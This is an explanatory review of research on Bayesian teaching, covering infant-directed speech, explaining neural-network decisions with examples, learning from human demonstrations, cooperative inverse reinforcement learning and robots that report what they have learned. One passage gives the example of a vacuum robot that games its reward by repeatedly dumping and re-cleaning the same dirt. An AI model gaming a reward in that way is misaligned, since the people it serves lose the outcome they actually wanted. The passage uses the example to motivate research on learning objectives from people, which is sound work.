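Researchers can also use the method to test whether existing data look like teaching. Adults who speak to infants exaggerate the vowels of "pot", "beet" and "boot", which makes them easier to tell apart. But some other vowels move closer together or become more variable, and several researchers had taken this as evidence that such speech isn't meant to teach. In *Infant-directed speech is consistent with teaching*, Eaves, Feldman and colleagues (2016) computed the best examples of twelve American English vowels for a learner who doesn't know how many vowels there are. These examples showed all three changes. Closer and more variable vowels can help because two overlapping round clusters look like one, but overlapping clusters that stretch in different directions form an X and can be told apart.

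The computed examples helped the intended learner sort ordinary adult speech, but made three other algorithms worse at it. Some vowels also moved differently in them than in real speech to infants, and Eaves and colleagues do not consider the match conclusive. Kalashnikova, Carignan and Burnham (2017) offer a competing explanation in *The origins of babytalk*. They measured mothers' tongues, lips and vocal tracts and traced the exaggerated vowels to a raised larynx, which they attribute to an unconscious effort to seem smaller and less threatening. If they are right, the exaggeration could have arisen without any intention to teach, even if it helps infants learn.

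### Explaining an AI's decisions with examples

The main application of Bayesian teaching is explaining AI systems to the people who use them. The target is the AI's decision, the learner is a model of the user, and the explanation is a few training examples that would lead this learner to the same decision. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (Yang, Vong and colleagues, 2021) tested this with ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies photographs.

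Participants saw a photograph and two categories, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and predicted which one a "robot" had chosen. They got no feedback. The network had misclassified 100 of the 150 photographs, and for those, the two options were the true category and the network's wrong answer. People who got the full explanation also saw two example images from each category. All five images came with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to the network's answer.

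Yang and colleagues modeled the user by adapting the same network to judge how well a photograph fits each pair of examples. The modeled user's probability of agreeing with the AI is the photograph's fit to the pair from the AI's category, divided by the sum of its fits to both pairs. Each photograph had on the order of 10¹¹ possible sets of four examples, but the researchers found that about a million sets usually covered the full range of probabilities. They counted a set as helpful if the probability of agreement was above 0.8.

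| Correct predictions of the AI's answer | No explanation (76 people) | Full explanation (66 people) |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| When the AI was wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Overall | 49.8% | 55.0% |

Without an explanation, people mostly predicted that the AI would give the answer they would have given, which Yang and colleagues call belief projection. Someone who knew every true category and always projected would score 100% when the AI was right, 0% when it was wrong and 33% overall. The pattern was stronger for familiar categories, where people did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong. The explanations weakened this tendency, so people noticed more of the AI's errors but also doubted more of its correct answers.

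The overall gain depends on the unusual mix of photographs. If the two rates stayed the same, the explanations would reduce overall accuracy for any AI that is right more than about 64% of the time. Catching errors may still be worth the lower overall accuracy where errors have serious consequences. However, 44% is below what guessing would achieve on the photographs that the AI got wrong.

Most of the improvement in catching errors seems to have come from the saliency maps. Across 631 participants and 15 versions of the task, the maps improved participants' predictions when the AI was wrong and worsened them when it was right. When the researchers pooled helpful and random examples, showing examples had no significant effect in either case. Helpful examples did better than random ones when the AI was right, but not clearly better when it was wrong (p = 0.08). Yang and colleagues also derived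 the maps from Bayesian teaching, by treating pixels as small examples, but the result is mathematically equivalent to an existing method. The study therefore supports using a model of the user to choose whole examples mainly for cases where the AI is right.

The stand-in's probabilities predicted which examples would help people when the AI was right, but had no relation to people's accuracy when the AI was wrong. An explanation by examples can work only as well as its model of the user, and here that model was a version of the AI itself. The method also does not show how the network reached its answer. It finds examples that would lead a learner to the same answer, and a person could learn to predict the AI from them while misunderstanding what it does internally.

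In a later test, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021, *Explainable AI for medical imaging*) recruited seven radiology residents and a medical student to work with a network that checks X-rays for pneumothorax, or air between the lung and the chest wall. For each X-ray, the researchers sampled 10,000 sets of four examples: a correct detection, a correct all-clear, a false alarm and a miss. They retrained the network's final decision step on each set alone and kept a set that led the network to its original answer with near certainty.

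Participants first made their own diagnosis, then studied the examples and predicted the AI's answer. They predicted it correctly for 6 of 8 X-rays on average, though the AI was wrong on half of them. Their predictions followed the AI's answers even after Folke and colleagues controlled for the participants' own diagnoses. Participants were also more willing to certify the AI for cases it got right than for those it got wrong.

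This is weak evidence that the examples themselves helped. Everyone saw the examples before predicting, so there was no comparison group. Participants also saw a map of the probability the network assigned to pneumothorax at each point in the X-ray. The network bases its answer on these probabilities, so people may have inferred the answer from the map.

### Helpful examples from networks and from people

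If a teacher neural network and a student neural network train together, they may develop a code that makes no sense to people, such as using a picture of a giraffe to mean "dog". This is another instance of the problem of multiple solutions, since any code works if both networks share it. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, avoided this problem by first training the student on random examples and then training the teacher for that fixed student, which corresponds to a single pass through Shafto's equations.

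The teacher network then taught rectangles by their opposite corners, as people do. For concepts such as "red", it had to find two pictures that shared only the required features. It did so 87% of the time, compared with 36% for randomly chosen pictures and 0% for networks that had trained together.

The examples also helped people modestly. In one test, 80 people classified new pictures with 76% accuracy after seeing the teacher network's examples and 71% after seeing random ones. In another, 60 people tried to learn categories of lines that clustered around two lengths. Those who saw the network's examples fully learned 18% of the categories, compared with 8% for the others. Milli and colleagues suspect that many people expected a single typical length, an assumption that wasn't built into the student network.

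Milli and colleagues started with a machine teacher, but a machine can also be the learner. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, studied how people teach regular expressions, which are rules that a string of characters either matches or doesn't, such as "exactly five digits". They analyzed examples from 39 people, who often gave a matching string and then changed it slightly so that it no longer matched, such as 12345 followed by 1234A. The teachers mislabeled 6.6% of their examples.

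Ouyang and Frank compared an ordinary Bayesian learner with one that expects a helpful teacher. The second learner did at least as well at every setting they tried, and in one case gave the right rule a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.25. It had no advantage at α = 1, the value Shafto and colleagues used throughout their 2014 paper. The test was also small, since the learner chose among only three rules at a time and its model of the teacher included only sets of examples that real people had produced. Ouyang and Frank warn that mislabeled examples could do more harm to a learner that assumes its teacher is helpful.

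Untrained teachers can also fall well short of the best strategy. In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners* (2010), Cakmak and Thomaz asked 24 people to teach a robot the concept "house", a pink triangle above a square, by arranging paper shapes of different colors and sizes. Five examples are enough if the teacher shows one house, then a second that differs in every irrelevant feature, and then three non-houses that each change a different relevant feature.

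Only six people gave the robot enough information to identify the concept exactly, and they used 10.7 examples on average. Nearly everyone sensibly began with a house, but only two changed all the irrelevant features at once. About a third of the non-houses were as informative as possible.

In a second experiment, ten people taught a simulated robot. Asking them to use as few examples as possible did not lead them to the best strategy. Another ten had the strategy explained to them. Most of them gave the positive examples correctly, but only one taught the concept in five examples. The usual mistake was to keep changing the same feature in the negative examples instead of moving on to the next. Still, those who got the robot to classify everything correctly needed about three steps on average, counting test questions, compared with about seven in the group only asked to use few examples.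 Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that people should supply the positive examples and robots should ask about the negative ones.

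## Learning from human demonstrations

People can teach a robot what a house is with labeled examples, but they usually teach a task by demonstrating it. The standard way for a machine to learn from demonstrations is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine receives rewards, which are numbers that measure how good each outcome is, and learns which actions bring the most reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches someone act and infers the reward they are pursuing.

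In Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the hypotheses are possible rewards and the data are a sequence of a person's actions. Computing the likelihood requires an assumption about how the person acts, usually that they know the reward and are simply doing the task, with occasional mistakes. An action is then more probable the more reward it can lead to, and the probability of the sequence is the product of the probabilities of its steps. This assumption about the person is a sampling assumption in the sense of Shafto's model. Like random sampling, it leaves out the possibility that the person is acting for the observer's benefit.

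### Doing a task and showing it

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, added that possibility. They took the teacher's equation from Shafto's 2014 paper and replaced the examples with a whole course of action, j, and the hypothesis with a reward, R:

P_showing(j|R) ∝ P_observing(R|j)^α

Here P_observing is the belief of an observer who thinks the person is simply doing the task. The calculation stops after this one step, so the modeled observer never realizes that the person is teaching.

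In an invented example, someone can reach goal A by a short path that would also suit goal B, or by a detour that suits only A. An observer who has equal priors and considers only which goals each path suits assigns A a probability of 1/2 after seeing the short path and 1 after seeing the detour. A teacher who follows the equation with α = 1 and ignores the detour's extra length therefore takes the detour with probability 1/(1 + 0.5), or 2/3.

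If the machine only has to choose between A and B, the detour gives it the right answer. But if it also has to learn which places along the way are good or bad, treating the detour as ordinary behavior may lead it to infer that the person likes detours or something on the longer path.

In the first experiment, 60 people moved around a grid with three possible goals, and Ho and colleagues analyzed data from 59. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, and the other for how well a partner did after seeing their moves. Reaching a goal already identifies it, but the second group still preferred routes that ruled out another goal early. For example, if the goal was up and to the right and another possible goal was at the lower right, they tended to go up first. They took such routes 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for the first group. They also swerved more on the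 way to the third goal, which the model had not predicted.

The second experiment, with 58 people after exclusions, used a grid of colored tiles. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, giving eight possible combinations. People doing the task took efficient routes to the goal, while people demonstrating it visited more of the safe colors and sometimes went back and forth between them. The demonstrators returned to a tile 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 in the other group. Both groups won about the same number of points, since extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how far people will go to teach when detours lose points.

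Ho and colleagues then gave the demonstrations to a standard algorithm that assumes people are just doing the task. Its estimates were closer to the true rewards when people had been showing the task rather than just doing it. But the researchers did not let the algorithm assign a positive value to any tile except the goal, so it could not infer that someone who circled over orange tiles enjoyed orange, which is the kind of mistake in the detour example.

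Human observers also learn more from deliberate demonstrations, mostly because of what the demonstrator does rather than what observers know about the demonstrator's intentions. For *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2018), new participants each watched one of 464 demonstrations from the tile experiment and judged which colors were safe. The researchers told some of them that the demonstrator was trying to show which colors were safe. Deliberate demonstrations raised the odds of a correct answer by a factor of 1.5, while telling observers about this intention raised the odds by a factor of 1.14. The effect of telling them did not detectably depend on whether the demonstrator had actually been teaching.

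The teacher in the 2018 model also has a reason to avoid detours that reduce the task reward, because it maximizes that reward plus κ (kappa) times the rise in the observer's belief in the right answer. κ sets how much weight the teacher gives to teaching. In *Communication in Action*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020) develop this into a general account of actions that both change the world and inform an observer. They build directly on Shafto's papers and thank him for comments on their drafts.

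### Giving a machine the right objective

Interpreting demonstrations correctly matters because people often fail to specify what they want. If a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, the robot can maximize its reward by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues use this example in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) to explain why a machine might do better to learn its objective from people.

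They find two flaws in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning as a solution. First, a robot that adopted the reward it inferred from watching its owner make coffee each morning would try to get coffee for itself. Second, efficient behavior is often poor teaching, since someone who makes coffee as fast as possible never shows the robot where to find more when it runs out.

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the person and the robot play a game in which both receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. A better-informed robot earns more for both of them, so the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, even though neither is added as a separate aim.

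In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person and a robot make paperclips, worth θ each to the person, and staples, worth 1 − θ each. The person first makes two items in any combination, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignores the robot makes two staples. The robot infers a preference for staples and makes 90, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 afterwards. In the best joint strategy, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55).

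Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated navigation on a grid with 500 randomly drawn rewards, without human participants. A standard learner did better on all three measures when a program chose demonstrations partly for what they would teach than when the program only maximized reward. The paper cites none of Shafto's work and reaches the idea of a demonstrator who teaches through game theory and research on optimal teaching instead.

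The best joint strategy assumes that the person and robot can coordinate perfectly before they start. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) uses Shafto's 2014 model to replace that assumption with one about how people teach. Griffiths co-wrote both the model and this paper. The person acts pedagogically, choosing actions partly for what the robot will learn from them. The robot is pragmatic, so it expects this and interprets the actions accordingly. As in the 2014 model, their strategies form a fixed point, but here the person wants to finish the task well and teaches only as far as that helps.

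In one of their simulations, a person wants to make soup and the robot initially expects salad. When the person waits instead of adding spinach, the pragmatic robot concludes that the person wants soup, because someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach then. A robot that assumes the person is simply doing the task fails to work out the recipe from the same actions.

When there were four possible recipes and the simulated person usually picked the best action, the pragmatic robot and the person cooked the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% under ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. When the person was much more erratic, the rates fell to 29% and 24%. The person was simulated to behave just as the pragmatic robot expected, so these figures show the benefit only when the robot's assumptions about the person are correct.

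Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their equations, like Shafto's, can have several solutions, and that large problems are still generally too hard to compute.

### When the robot wrongly expects to be taught

The detour example also shows how a learner who mistakenly expects teaching can favor the wrong goal. A teacher of A takes the short path one time in three, whereas a teacher of B always takes it, so a learner who expects teaching and sees the short path gives B a probability of 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. But someone who wants A and is simply doing the task will take the short path because it is shorter. A learner who expects no teaching would stay undecided between A and B after seeing the same path.

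Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, proved that this mistake is never less costly than the opposite one. Their literal person just does the task, and their literal robot assumes this. Their pedagogic person teaches the literal robot, and their pedagogic robot expects such a teacher. In any game where the person and robot share a payoff, the four pairs rank as follows, with ties possible:

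1. pedagogic person, pedagogic robot
2. pedagogic person, literal robot
3. literal person, literal robot
4. literal person, pedagogic robot

The proof compares each pair with the next. The pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for the pedagogic person, so the first pair does at least as well as the second. With a literal robot, the pedagogic person does at least as well as the literal person, so the second pair ranks at least as high as the third. The literal robot is the best partner for the literal person, so the third pair ranks at least as high as the fourth.

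Real people may not fit these definitions, so Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected in 2016. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot identified the reward significantly less often from people doing the task than the literal robot did from people teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people trying to teach, though the difference was not significant.

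One reason may be that many of the teachers did not follow the pedagogic model, much like the people in other experiments who fell back on rules of thumb. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of the people who were doing the task, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those who were teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated teachers who followed the pedagogic model only 70% of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. That would still have put the pedagogic robot ahead, so real teachers must have departed from the model in other ways too.

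A model that mixed literal and pedagogic behavior predicted people's moves far better than either model alone, but a robot that used it was no better at inferring the reward. Milli and Dragan explain that a model can predict actions well and still be poor at telling goals apart. Suppose a model correctly treats an action as equally likely under two goals, one of which is more common in the data. With equal priors, the robot can't infer from the action which goal the person has. A model that overstates the action's probability under the more common goal predicts behavior less accurately, but the robot using it infers the goal correctly more often.

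Milli and Dragan's paper uses the cooperative inference equations from Shafto's group, so its criticism comes from within the same framework. The criticism applies more to robots than to people, who may be more flexible about when to assume they are being taught. Ho and colleagues (2020) note that an observer could try to infer both what a demonstrator wants and whether the demonstrator means to communicate it. Milli and Dragan suggest helping the demonstrator instead, by making robots that are easier for people to teach.

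### Assistance after one round of reasoning

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, return to the pragmatic robot with a method that requires much less computation. The method starts from a robot that takes behavior literally, works out how a person would act to inform that robot, and builds a robot that expects people to act that way. They cite Shafto's 2014 paper as background in cognitive science but build mainly on the work of Fisac and colleagues.

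Their example starts with two stacked blocks. A person adds one block, and then a robot adds another. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. A literal robot expects a person who wants the wide shape to start at the side every time, and one who wants the tall shape to do so half the time. If the robot's prior probability for the wide shape is b, its posterior after the person places a block at the side is 2b/(1 + b).

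When b is below 1/3, this posterior is below 1/2, and the robot puts its own block on top. Nothing the person does can then produce the wide shape. The pragmatic robot comes to interpret a block at the side as meaning the wide shape, because someone who wanted the tall one would have put a block on top, which is a clearer signal. The line game produces the same kind of convention. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this robot corrigible because the person can correct its initial belief, however strong it is.

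They proved that one round of reasoning gives the best joint strategy if every goal has its own signals, sending them carries no penalty, and the person reliably picks the best action. The detour example would fail the second condition if the longer path took more time. They checked the method by calculation on the block example and did not test it on people.

In reply to Milli and Dragan, they argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control because it responds more strongly to their actions, whether or not its model of them is accurate. But people benefit from this control only if the robot interprets their actions correctly. Suppose one person in five wants the wide shape, and the robot is programmed with this figure. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot is always right if people signal as its model predicts. If they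 simply do the task, however, those who want the tall shape start at the side half the time, which leads the pragmatic robot to build the wide one and lowers its success rate to 60%. Milli and Dragan's objection therefore still applies to this example.

### Learners that report what they have understood

A learner can also help by telling the teacher what it has understood. In *What Do You Think I Think?* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), the learner estimates what the teacher thinks it knows and tells the teacher when that differs from what it actually knows. The paper presents this as a complement to Shafto's 2014 model and uses a different mathematical framework to represent one mind's beliefs about another.

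Participants taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards into two bins, such as red cards in one and blue cards in the other. Cards also differed in fill, number and shape. People tend to keep showing cards that look typical of the rule and neglect cards that would rule out alternatives. When the learner detected this, it said what the teacher seemed to be teaching and named an alternative that was still possible. Two comparison learners only reported how sure they were about parts of the rule. One gave extra reports when the first learner's model would have triggered a correction, and the other gave them at random times.

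Callaghan and colleagues had 35 people each teach all three learners in person and analyzed data from 30 of them. People chose more informative cards after the corrections than after the extra reports from either comparison learner. They also rated this feedback more useful, at 3.62 compared with 3.14 for both of the others.

The practical gains were less clear. People placed about as many unnecessary cards after the learner knew the rule, took as long over each card and spent as long on the whole session. They were also no more confident that the learner had understood, and many said the learners seemed alike. Callaghan and colleagues suggest the task was too simple for larger differences to appear.

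In *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning*, a 2026 paper for a 2027 conference, Mirenzi and Admoni applied the idea to a robot with several teachers. If one person teaches the robot where to put the cup, the next may waste time teaching it again. Their robot starts each teacher's turn by showing two table arrangements and marking the one it believes is better. It can choose a pair that summarizes its average belief, or the pair that best corrects the teacher's misconceptions about what it knows. Mirenzi and Admoni build on the card study and cite Shafto's paper only as background.

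They first simulated four teachers who took turns and did not see each other's lessons. The number of rounds needed to reach a set level of accuracy grew in proportion to the number of features the robot had to learn about. The robot needed about 0.8 rounds per feature with teachers who always knew what it had learned, 1.1 with uninformed teachers and 0.95 with teachers who received corrections. Summaries helped with 10 features but not with 20 or more. A robot that chose its own questions needed about 1.6 rounds per feature.

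In the human study, 101 people taught a simulated robot where to place a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each person taught under every condition, alternating with a computer teacher whose lessons they could not see. The robot's final estimate was closer to the true preferences with corrections than with no statements or with summaries. The effects were 0.30 and 0.24 standard deviations of the within-person differences, respectively.

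The final estimate also reflects the computer teacher's lessons, so Mirenzi and Admoni separately measured how much the robot improved during people's own turns. It still improved more with corrections than with no statements (0.24), but not significantly more than with summaries (0.07, p = 0.48). The study therefore gives some evidence that people teach better when a robot reports what it knows, but does not show that tailoring the report to their mistaken beliefs helps further.
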